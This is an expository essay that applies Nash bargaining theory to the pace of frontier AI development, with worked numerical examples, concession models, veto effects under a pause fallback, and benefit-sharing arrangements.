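# Nash bargaining over the pace of AI development, and what happens if the parties fail to agree

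## Why treat the pace of AI development as a bargain?

The pace of AI development is the speed at which companies and governments build AI systems more capable than any that exist at the time. The slowest pace is a pause, which halts this frontier development, usually temporarily. At the fastest pace, developers go as fast as their money, chips and researchers allow. We can write the pace as a number x, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed, so a proposal about pace is a value of x.

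Everyone has to live with the same pace of AI development, so differences in taste cannot be settled in the usual way, by letting each person choose. A patient who thinks her hospital has adopted AI too hastily can look for another hospital, but someone who wants the frontier to move slower or faster cannot choose a different pace for herself.

The question became practical in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for it. There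 is considerable agreement on slowing down, but supporters may have quite different paces in mind.

### Why people want different paces

Some of the difference comes from what people stand to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be best for people already alive. A faster pace means an earlier launch. He compares the launch to surgery that may kill the patient, for a condition that will be fatal if untreated.

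His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, on the assumption that medicine could then hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If r is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now lengthens expected life whenever (1 − r) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is to say whenever r is below about 97%. The general cutoff is

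r < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is before and after.

The 97% cutoff is so high mainly because it assumes 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. If success brought only 60 years of remaining life, the cutoff would fall to a third. Two people with the same information can also have different cutoffs, because the launch would improve some lives more than others. With the same 60 years, someone whose life would become twice as good after the launch would have a cutoff of two thirds. A person who is already comfortable has less to gain and so accepts less risk.

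Timing divides people further, even when they agree on the facts, because waiting makes the launch safer but some of them will not live through the wait. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a launch today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 5%. Launching now gives everyone an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy the result. A frail person with a 10% chance of dying each year has about a 35% chance of being alive in ten years, so waiting lowers her chance to roughly 33%. For a healthy young adult with a yearly risk of 0.1%, waiting raises it to about 94%. The frail person would therefore want to launch now, and the young adult would want to wait.

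Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are satisfied and secure. People who are more averse to gambling with their remaining years will also want to wait longer. He observes that few people would take a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails.

Bostrom attaches several caveats to his argument. It concerns narrow self-interest, which may not match people's actual preferences. Groups may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is or how good life afterwards would be. An old person who loves her grandchild may want a slower pace than would be best for her alone, though Bostrom thinks concern for kin might roughly cancel out, since the young also love their parents and grandparents. Some people want speed for profit, influence or glory. He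 also deliberately leaves out the value of future generations. Many living people care whether humanity has a future, and for them the surgery comparison omits a large part of what would be lost in a catastrophe.

Bostrom's account explains why even well-informed people would be in conflict over pace, but it is much less informative about who actually wants what, and the evidence on that is thinner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation, compared respondents who saw more risk in AI with those who saw less. The two groups differed mainly over the objective they wanted regulation to serve, and less over its mode or level. This is consistent with beliefs about danger shaping preferences, but a preference for safety-oriented rules doesn't imply a preference for a particular pace.

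### Why adding up utilities does not settle it

An economist might first ask which pace does the most good overall. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a benevolent social planner, a single decision-maker acting for all of humanity, would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. Their planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer to do without transformative AI altogether, though this result can reverse if utility has no upper bound. Bostrom's calculations also mostly take the standpoint of the population as a whole. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off probably makes the best launch date earlier.

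A planner of this kind has to put everyone's gains and losses on one scale, which the standard theory of utility does not provide. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version from the 1940s, a person's utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the gamble she prefers is always the one with the higher average.

The numbers come from gambles like the coin flip. Suppose a woman who expects to live 40 more years is offered a gamble between 80 more years and immediate death. She refuses at even odds, but when the chance of 80 years reaches 70%, she is indifferent between taking the gamble and keeping her 40 years. If we assign 0 to immediate death and 1 to 80 years, her 40 years must get 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

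The choice of 0 for death and 1 for 80 years was arbitrary. If the scale had instead run from 5 for death to 15 for 80 years, the 40 years would have come out at 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. Each new number is ten times the old one plus five, and both scales predict exactly the same choices. On either scale, the step from death to 40 years is 70% of the step from death to 80 years. Her choices determine only such ratios between gaps, so they can't show whether she cares about her life more intensely than her neighbour cares about his.

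This rules out simply adding up people's utilities. Suppose a cautious person assigns 3 to a slow pace and 1 to a fast one, and an eager person assigns 1 to the slow pace and 2 to the fast one. The slow pace wins by 4 to 3. If we multiply the eager person's numbers by ten, which changes none of his choices, the fast pace wins by 21 to 13. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, a forum post on the same difficulty, concludes that summing people's utility functions is "poorly defined".

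Fixing the sum requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's. People make such judgements all the time, and philosophers have defended systematic ways of making them. But they are hard to rely on when setting the pace of AI development, because the stakes include early death, centuries of extra life and human extinction, and each side has a strong reason to insist that its own stake is larger.

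### Agreement, and what happens without it

The alternative is to look for a pace that each party prefers to what would happen if they failed to agree. Each party only has to compare outcomes for itself, so nobody has to judge whose gain is bigger.

Theorists call this a bargaining problem. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the two-party case by the set of possible agreements, each described by the utility it gives each party, and the disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Often many agreements are better than the disagreement point for both parties, so they need a rule for choosing among them. John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) calls this rule arguably the best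 known.

This approach depends on what "no agreement" means, and for AI it could mean at least three things. One is a pause, for instance under a law that forbids frontier development until the parties consent to it. Another is the current course, the pace that results if policy and company behaviour don't change. A third is a race, in which rivals develop at full speed and the danger rises because each takes less care for fear of losing. The same two people with the same preferences can end up at quite different paces depending on which of these would follow failed talks. Someone eager for fast development, for example, has a lot to lose if failure brings a pause, and much less if it brings the current course.

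The fallback in a bargain is what happens if talks fail, which may be very different from the world before the dispute. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a paper about humans bargaining with AI systems, separates the two. Its no-interaction baseline is how well off each side would be if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is how well off each side would be if talks broke down, and it can be far worse when one party is able to harm the other. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, and still leave the weaker party worse off than if the two had never met. Likewise, a person who would rather that nobody had built frontier AI may do well to accept a fairly fast pace if the alternative is a race.

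### Who the parties are

The parties to the bargain can be people, companies or governments. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, treat any entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. This includes a company that pursues profit and a government that pursues its citizens' safety and well-being. Several bargains over the same x are therefore possible.

If the parties are citizens, or groups of them, the differences that Bostrom describes put the frail and the healthy on opposing sides. Billions of people will not actually negotiate, so a bargain at this level is a thought experiment about what they could all accept.

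**Companies.** A lab weighs commercial leadership against a danger that falls mostly on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk their speed adds. In his illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through what he calls the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months when a common rule limits how much of their computing power goes to research. Labs in this position have something to bargain about, and some of their leaders seem to agree. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing consensus in the industry that a slowdown may be needed and that no single lab is in a position to slow down alone.

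A government that restrains its own industry may lose its lead to a foreign programme, so its preferred pace depends on what its rival does. A bargain between two governments also hides disagreements within each country, such as those between old and young people, because one negotiator represents everyone.

The parties to the bargain may change as talks widen. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, a speaker at a round of protests for an AI pause, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Bostrom notes that in practice nobody has full control over the timing, and the actors who influence it have different preferences. Two companies may settle on a pace far from any that their customers, or a third country, would have accepted.

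### What researchers have modelled so far

No published model appears to compute a Nash bargain over the pace of AI development with a pause as the disagreement point, though several come close in different ways.

Another paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), comes closest to treating pace as a bargain. It models two countries that consider pausing together. In its worked example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. Lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and saved development costs for 0.6. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one left waiting gets 0.6, so each is tempted to cheat. One country proposes a level of monitoring, and the other accepts or refuses. Each will join only if its payoff after paying for the monitoring is still higher than in the race. Gan stresses that these values are illustrative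 and that no evidence guides the main ones. The model is structured as a bargain with a race as the fallback, but it examines whether a pause can hold and does not have the countries choose among many possible speeds.

Other race models also leave out negotiation over the pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can pause or race as their capabilities outpace safety, and looks for restraint that each firm would maintain without a contract. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out how bad a catastrophe must be for a leading country to do better under a moratorium than by racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race even though they expect it to leave them worse off, because each fears that the other will get there first. These papers are mostly useful for the disagreement point, because they describe what may happen to parties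 who do not settle.

Some work does model bargaining over AI, but over things other than its pace. Mohseni applies a weighted version of Nash's solution to the division of resources between humans and AI systems. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that might jointly own a powerful AI system. If they cannot agree on the system's policy, each may build its own, under time pressure that leaves less time for safety. The analysis below therefore combines Nash's bargaining theory with what the race models imply about failure to agree.

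## How does the Nash solution choose a pace?

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain from cooperating, in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He made the idealised assumptions that both are rational, bargain equally well, and know each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This last assumption fits a pause that lasts until both parties agree to end it, but not a race, in which each developer's speed endangers the other. A race therefore needs separate treatment.

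### An example with two parties

Suppose that a cautious party and an eager party have to agree on one pace, and that frontier development stays paused until they do. Their gains over a pause from a pace x are

cautious party: 0.4x − x²

eager party: 2x − x².

These numbers are illustrative and simple enough that a reader can check the results by hand. In each formula, the first term can represent benefits that grow in proportion to the pace, and the second, dangers that grow faster than the pace.

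The cautious party gains most at a pace of 0.2, where her gain is 0.04. Her gain then shrinks to zero at 0.4, so she prefers a pause to any pace above 0.4. The eager party's gain keeps growing up to full speed, where it reaches 1. In general, a party with the gain ax − x² gains most at a pace of a/2 and is indifferent between a pause and a pace of a.

These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the eager party's gain of 0.75 at half speed means that he is indifferent between half speed for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of full speed and a 25% chance of a pause. The units are arbitrary, so the fact that his largest gain is 25 times hers has no meaning, and the x² in both formulas does not imply that the two would suffer equally from a catastrophe.

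Each pace gives a pair of gains. A pace of 0.2 gives (0.04, 0.36), with the cautious party's gain first, and a pace of 0.3 gives (0.03, 0.51). The pairs that the parties can reach form the feasible set. Because we are counting gains over a pause, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, also requires that some agreement be better for both parties than disagreement. Here every pace between 0 and 0.4 is better for both. Within that range, the eager party always prefers a faster pace, while the cautious party prefers 0.2.

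### Nash's axioms

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, then showed that only one rule, maximizing the product of gains, meets them all. Textbooks usually list four conditions.

Pareto efficiency requires that the parties never settle on an agreement if another one would be better for both. In the example, this rules out every pace below 0.2, because both parties would gain by speeding up to 0.2. From 0.2 to 1, any change that helps one party hurts the other, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which of those paces they choose.

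Under the symmetry axiom, the parties should gain equally if swapping their places would leave the bargaining problem unchanged. Nash described this as an expression of equal bargaining skill. Osborne points out that the axiom directly restricts the outcome only in symmetric problems, and the example isn't one.

Invariance is the requirement that the agreement not depend on the zero or the unit of either party's utility scale, since neither affects anyone's choices. Nash built this into his setup instead of including it among his numbered assumptions. He gave the disagreement outcome a utility of zero and noted that each party's unit was still arbitrary.

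Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. Suppose the rule picks 0.26 when every pace from 0 to 1 is available, and a new law then forbids any pace above 0.3. The parties should still choose 0.26, since it is still available. Nash argued that two rational people who would regard an agreement as fair given a wide choice should be willing to promise not to pursue options they were not going to use. The lecture notes *Bargaining* similarly suggest that an outcome only becomes easier to justify as its competitors disappear.

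This last axiom is controversial. The cautious party might object that the law has cut the best the eager party could hope for from nearly 0.4 to 0.3 but left her own best pace unchanged, so the compromise should move toward it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an alternative to Nash's, accommodates such objections.

### Why the axioms lead to the product

Nash's short proof shows what each axiom contributes. It starts with the feasible agreement that has the largest product of gains, and rescales each party's gains so that both equal 1 at that agreement. The invariance axiom allows this rescaling, which in the example multiplies the cautious party's gains by about 27.4 and the eager party's by about 2.21.

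On these new scales, no feasible agreement gives the parties gains that add up to more than 2. To see why, suppose that one did, with gains p and q. The parties could then agree on a gamble that leads to this agreement with a small probability ε and otherwise to the one where both gains are 1. Their expected gains would be 1 + ε(p − 1) and 1 + ε(q − 1), and the product of these is

1 + ε(p + q − 2) + ε²(p − 1)(q − 1).

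If p + q is greater than 2, the middle term is positive, and for a small enough ε it outweighs the last term. The gamble's product would then be above 1, which is impossible because we started from the agreement with the largest product, 1.

If we plot the two gains on the axes of a graph, every feasible pair lies on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. We can draw a large square around all these pairs, with one side on that line, so that the square is symmetric across the diagonal where the gains are equal. If every point in the square were feasible, the problem would be symmetric, so the parties would gain equally. By efficiency, their gains would also lie on the line, so they would settle at (1, 1).

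The actual problem has only some of the square's options, but (1, 1) is one of them, so it is still the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Changing back to the original units turns (1, 1) into the agreement with the largest product of gains, so no rule that picks a different agreement satisfies all four axioms.

Without the symmetry axiom, the solution maximizes a weighted product of the parties' gains, in which one party's gain can count for more than the other's. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) studies rules that meet still weaker conditions but keep efficiency and invariance. Those rules belong to a wider family that includes the weighted product as an extreme case.

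### The pace in the example

For parties with gains ax − x² and bx − x², the Nash product is

x²(a − x)(b − x) = abx² − (a + b)x³ + x⁴.

At the maximum its slope is zero. Differentiating and dividing by x gives

4x² − 3(a + b)x + 2ab = 0,

and the smaller root is the Nash pace. As a check, when a and b are equal the parties want the same thing, and the smaller root is a/2, their shared favourite.

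With a = 0.4 and b = 2 the equation becomes 4x² − 7.2x + 1.6 = 0. Its roots are about 0.26 and 1.54, and the larger one is beyond full speed. So the parties settle on a pace of about 0.26, a little faster than the cautious party's ideal of 0.2.

At the Nash solution, a small change in pace raises one party's gain by about the same percentage as it lowers the other's. If the pace rose by 0.001, for example, the cautious party would lose about 0.33% of her gain and the eager party would add about 0.33% to his. At a slower pace, speeding up would raise the eager party's gain by a larger percentage than it would lower the cautious party's, and at a faster pace the opposite would be true. Percentages are the same in any unit, so the rule works without a common scale for the two parties' gains.

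At 0.26 the cautious party gains about 0.036 and the eager party about 0.45, but we can't compare these figures to decide who did better. The same is true in Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gains 5. Nash notes that the utility functions are arbitrary, so if we doubled Jack's numbers, he would gain 10 and the same swap would still be the solution.

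### Changing one party's scale

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let u be the eager party's utility from some agreement and d his utility from disagreement. Restate his utilities on a new scale by multiplying them by a positive number k and adding a constant m. His gain is then

(ku + m) − (kd + m) = k(u − d).

The constant cancels out, and the Nash product at every pace is k times what it was. Multiplying the curve by a positive number makes it taller but doesn't move its peak, so the solution is still 0.26. As *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains, the original unit had no intrinsic meaning, so the old and new numbers describe the same bargaining problem and should have the same solution. Mohseni uses the same step to show that rescaling an AI system's utility leaves its agreement with humans unchanged, even when the two sides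 have unequal weights.

The pace that maximizes the sum of utilities does change when one party's utility is rescaled. In the example, the two gains add up to 2.4x − 2x², which is largest at a pace of 0.60. If we multiply the eager party's gains by ten, the sum becomes 20.4x − 11x², which is largest at 0.93. If we multiply the cautious party's gains by ten instead, the maximizing pace falls to 0.27.

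| Pace | Cautious party's gain | Eager party's gain | Product | Sum | Sum with eager party's gain × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.190 | 0.0057 | 0.22 | 1.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.0144 | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| 0.26 | 0.036 | 0.452 | **0.0165** | 0.49 | 4.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.510 | 0.0153 | 0.54 | 5.13 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.640 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.40 |
| 0.60 | −0.120 | 0.840 | not acceptable | **0.72** | 8.28 |
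| 0.93 | −0.493 | 0.995 | not acceptable | 0.50 | **9.46** |

Maximizing the sum also leads to paces that the cautious party would refuse. At a pace of 0.60 she is worse off than under a pause, so she has no reason to sign.

Payments between the parties would change this. When bargainers can pay each other and their utility is roughly proportional to money, Nash's solution is to choose whatever makes their total profit largest and use payments to split it equally. If the gains in the example were sums of money, the parties would develop at 0.60, for a total of 0.72. The eager party would pay the cautious party 0.48, leaving each with 0.36. The gains can be added in this case because money gives the parties a common unit. When the stakes are things like early death or human extinction, it is much harder to find a payment that would make up for a faster pace.

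### Why the parties don't gamble

Nash's proof relied on gambles between agreements, so the parties in the example should also be free to gamble on the pace, such as by tossing a coin between a slow pace and a fast one. Such gambles matter to the theory because they make the feasible set convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two feasible pairs is also feasible.

In the example, though, gambling never helps. Consider a lottery over paces with an average of m and a variance of v, where variance measures how widely the possible paces spread around the average. A party with the gain ax − x² expects

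am − m² − v

from the lottery, compared with am − m² from the pace m for certain. Both parties would therefore do better by dropping the lottery and adopting its average. For instance, a coin toss between 0.20 and 0.32 averages 0.26. The cautious party expects 0.0328 from the toss and gets 0.0364 from a certain 0.26. For the eager party the figures are 0.4488 and 0.4524.

The same holds whenever both gain functions are concave, meaning that each further increase in pace adds less than the one before, or does more harm. For every lottery there is then a fixed pace that both parties like at least as much, so we can look for the solution without considering lotteries.

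In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik applies similar reasoning to a race to control the first artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas). The two sides are equally strong and have opposed values. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. If the two sides care most about different things, a compromise might give each 60 for certain. But Tomasik describes an exception, an agent whose values have increasing returns. Someone who thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable would rather have a 50% chance of all the universe's matter than half of it for certain.

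An eager party could have preferences like that about pace. Suppose he is a developer who believes that only a full-speed effort has any chance of success, so his gain is 1 at full speed and 0 at any slower pace. Then no pace adopted with certainty is better for both parties than a pause, because the cautious party refuses full speed and he gains nothing from any slower pace. A lottery could still be better for both. If the parties adopt her favourite pace of 0.2 but leave a probability p of full speed, his expected gain is p and hers is 0.04(1 − p) − 0.6p, which is 0.04 − 0.64p. The product of these gains is largest when p is 1/32, or about 3%. It is hard to imagine governments signing a treaty with a 3% chance of full-speed development, but given those preferences both parties would prefer it to a pause.

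Lotteries also matter when the parties have very few options. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses Nash's solution to choose between conflicting moral theories, treating each theory as a bargainer. If there are only two options, the bargainers have equal weight, and disagreement is as bad for each as the option it likes less, the solution is a fair coin toss between them.

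### Reaching the agreement by concessions

The axioms identify an agreement without describing how anyone would reach it, which *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) treats as a drawback of the axiomatic approach. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed a second way to reach a solution, by modeling the negotiation itself. An older model, which the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen developed in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930) to study conflicts such as those between employers and workers, leads to the same result. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it implies Nash's outcome, as Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*.

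Zeuthen's principle is that the next concession comes from the party less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose each party has made an offer. Each can accept the other's offer or insist on its own and risk the collapse of the talks. With gains counted from the disagreement point, insisting is worthwhile as long as the chance of collapse is below

(gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / (gain from own offer).

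This is the party's risk limit. In the example, say the cautious party opens with 0.20 and the eager party with 0.38. (He knows that she would prefer a collapse to anything above 0.4.) Her own offer is worth 0.04 to her and his is worth 0.0076, so she would hold out at any risk of collapse up to 81%. His own offer is worth 0.616 to him and hers is worth 0.36, so his limit is 42%. He has more to lose from a collapse, relative to what he would gain by winning the argument, and so he concedes. The talks might then go like this:

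| Round | Cautious party's offer | Eager party's offer | Cautious party's risk limit | Eager party's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 81% | 42% | Eager |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 25% | 29% | Cautious |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 22% | 17% | Eager |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 9% | 10% | Cautious |

The offers close in on 0.26, and a little algebra shows why. Write C₁ and E₁ for the two parties' gains from the cautious party's offer, and C₂ and E₂ for their gains from the eager party's offer. The cautious party has the lower risk limit when

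(C₁ − C₂)/C₁ < (E₂ − E₁)/E₂,

which simplifies to C₁E₁ < C₂E₂. The party that concedes is therefore always the one whose offer has the smaller Nash product. To put the pressure back on the other side, it has to make an offer with a larger product than the one it faces. The products rise with each round of this, and the concessions stop at the maximum, because no offer can beat it.

*Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) points out some oddities in the model as a description of real talks. Each party worries that the other will quit but doesn't consider quitting itself. Each also treats its latest offer as one that the other must accept or reject outright, even though the parties keep making offers. And if the gain functions aren't concave, the Nash product can have several peaks, so parties who look only at small changes may get stuck on a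 lower one.

Dias and Vetschera (2022) drop the threat to quit in a later version, *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*. The risk of breakdown grows while both parties refuse to move, for instance because an authority might lose patience and impose a bad outcome on both. Eventually the risk exceeds what one party will accept, and that party concedes. The parties don't need to know each other's preferences, but a party that overestimates the risk will concede faster than it needs to.

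This version also gives a meaning to the weights that appear when the symmetry axiom is dropped. Dias and Vetschera define a party's confidence by how close to its own offer it expects the talks to end. Two equally confident parties reach the ordinary Nash solution. If one is more confident, the outcome maximises a weighted product that favours that party, and only the ratio of their confidence matters. If the eager party in the example were twice as confident as the cautious party, its gain would count twice in the product and the pace would be about 0.29.

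Osborne describes a stricter model, in which the parties take turns making offers and the talks have a small chance of collapsing after each refusal. Each party offers just enough for the other to accept at once. With a 10% chance of collapse, the pace in the example would be about 0.24 if the cautious party made the first offer and about 0.28 if the eager party did. At 1%, both figures round to 0.26, and they converge on the Nash solution as the chance approaches zero. Osborne concludes that the disagreement point should be what the parties get when talks collapse through events outside their control. It should not be a party's outside option, which is what that party could get by choosing to leave the talks.

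## What pace results if disagreement means a pause?

If development stays paused until everyone consents, the cautious party can get a pause by refusing every offer. She therefore rejects any pace above 0.4, her acceptance limit, which is the fastest pace that is at least as good for her as disagreement. The eager party would accept even full speed.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general rule that an option is a candidate for agreement only if it leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would. The parties apply this test before they multiply their gains. Each person therefore has a veto, and the lowest acceptance limit caps the pace for everyone, whatever the group's size.

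### Ninety eager people and ten cautious ones

Suppose that 100 people have to agree. Ninety have the eager party's preferences and ten have the cautious party's. The Nash product now has 100 factors:

(0.4x − x²)¹⁰ × (2x − x²)⁹⁰.

Setting the slope of the Nash product to zero gives 25x² − 37x + 10 = 0, and the smaller root, about 0.36, is the bargained pace. The sum of the 100 gains, 184x − 100x², is largest at a pace of 0.92. At that pace each cautious person would be 0.48 worse off than under a pause, twelve times the most she could gain at any pace.

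| Eager people out of 100 | Pace with the largest Nash product | Pace with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 99 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As eager people replace cautious ones, the agreed pace rises slowly toward 0.4. It jumps to full speed only when the last cautious person is replaced.

The size of each group still matters below the limit. In an even split, a cautious person gains 0.036, close to her maximum of 0.04. When cautious people are outnumbered nine to one, she gains 0.016. A large majority can take most of her possible gain from an agreement, but it can't leave her worse off than a pause would.

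### Weights as exponents

Raising gains to the powers 10 and 90 is an example of a weighted Nash product. In a bargain between two parties, it is

(cautious party's gain)^α × (eager party's gain)^β,

where α and β are positive weights. They can represent the number of people on each side, or one side's greater bargaining power. The weights have to be exponents because multiplying a party's gain by nine only restates it in another unit, which leaves the solution where it was.

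Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 1 and 9 would also lead to a pace of 0.36. At that pace, going faster by 0.001 would reduce the cautious party's gain by about 2% and increase the eager party's by about 0.22%. Her percentage loss is nine times his percentage gain, which matches the ratio of their weights.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight each moral theory by a person's confidence in it. They note that splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the outcome, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one. Likewise, if weights follow headcount, eager people can't speed up development by splitting into more delegations, though they can if every delegation has equal weight.

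No amount of bargaining weight can push the agreement past a party's acceptance limit. Mohseni proves a result of this kind for bargains between humans and an AI system. As the AI system's share of the total weight approaches 1, the agreement approaches the best outcome for the AI system that humans would still accept. In the pace example, the eager party's best acceptable outcome is 0.4.

### A person who loses at every pace

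Adding one more person, whose gain is −0.1x − x², leaves a pause as the only outcome that all 101 people can accept, because she prefers it to every positive pace. Nash's solution then doesn't strictly apply, since it requires at least one agreement that everybody prefers to disagreement. Allowing lotteries over paces doesn't help, because her expected gain from a lottery with average m and variance v is −0.1m − m² − v, which is below zero unless the lottery is certain to produce a pause.

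Her loss at a pace of 0.01 is only 0.0011, but the unit of her utility scale is arbitrary. A method that avoids interpersonal comparison therefore gives the others no grounds for dismissing her loss as trivial.

Some real people may have preferences like hers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom says they see superintelligence as almost certain doom. Someone who believes this could reasonably prefer a halt to any positive pace.

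The problem gets worse as the group grows, even if nobody is this opposed. Suppose people's acceptance limits are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2. The lowest limit would average 0.2 among nine people and 0.02 among 99. A bargain among billions of individuals with a pause as the fallback would almost certainly end in a pause or something close to one. Whether a pause deserves to be the fallback is a question of fairness that arithmetic can't settle.

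### Bargaining through groups

One reply is that people should bargain through groups, as they do when governments negotiate treaties. Suppose that the 90 eager people form one group, and the ten cautious people and the objector form another. Each group sends a delegate who shares the preferences of its median member, the one with as many members wanting a faster pace as a slower one. The second group's median member is cautious, so its delegate will accept paces up to 0.4. With weights of 90 and 11, the delegates agree on about 0.35, a pace that the objector would have vetoed.

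The delegates can be chosen by ranking members by the pace they want, without comparing anyone's utility. But grouping moves the veto from individuals to whoever controls a group, so the result depends on who belongs to which group. If all 101 people formed one group, the median member would be eager and would choose full speed. If the objector lived in a country where most people agreed with her, her government could still hold everyone else to a pause.

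### Sharing the benefits

The eager party could instead offer the cautious party a share of what AI produces, such as a yearly payment or free access to new medicines, in return for a faster pace. Suppose this raises her gain from 0.4x − x² to 0.8x − x². Her acceptance limit doubles to 0.8. If sharing doesn't reduce his own gain, the equation for the Nash pace becomes 4x² − 8.4x + 3.2 = 0, and the parties agree on 0.50. Both are better off than at 0.26.

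Sharing usually does reduce his gain, 2x − x². He no longer has the money or computing power that she receives, and collecting it may discourage investment. We can represent the reduction by lowering the 2.

| Sharing arrangement | Agreed pace | Cautious party's gain | Eager party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.036 | 0.45 |
| Free for the eager party | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Cuts his 2 to 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
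| Cuts his 2 to 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The eager party would accept the moderate cut, because the faster pace is worth more to him than what he gives up. At the larger cut, he would rather share nothing. He breaks even at a cut of about 0.58.

The promise also has to be believable. Most of the benefits would arrive after the AI had been built, when the eager party no longer needed the cautious party's consent. A payment is worth nothing to the cautious party if a catastrophe kills her first, so no share of the proceeds would persuade someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone.

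Making development safer may work better for people who mainly worry about catastrophe. If better safety methods halved the danger at every pace for both parties, their gains would be 0.4x − 0.5x² and 2x − 0.5x². Her acceptance limit would again be 0.8, and the agreed pace would double to about 0.52. The objector would still refuse, because in her formula even a slow, safe pace is a loss.

### What a pause is worth

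A pause counts as zero in the example because we measure gains relative to it, but harms would continue during one. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or around 62 million a year. The world would also remain exposed to dangers from other technologies and from existing AI.

His calculation that an average person could gain from launching superintelligence at any risk up to 97% bears directly on this. It compares launching now with never launching, so the fallback is a permanent pause. In a second model, he lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant proportion each year and lets the launch happen at any time. His formula for the best waiting time implies that launching at once is best only if the risk is no greater than

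(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 in his example), and r is the yearly rate at which research reduces the catastrophe risk.

If r is zero, the ceiling is 97%, as before. If research cuts the risk by 5% a year, the ceiling is about 32%, and at 10% a year it is about 19%. At a risk of 32%, another year's research would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but a person's 2.5% chance of dying in that year would lower her 68% chance of a good outcome by about as much. So the same person might accept a 97% risk to escape a permanent pause but only a 32% risk to escape a pause that could end at the best moment.

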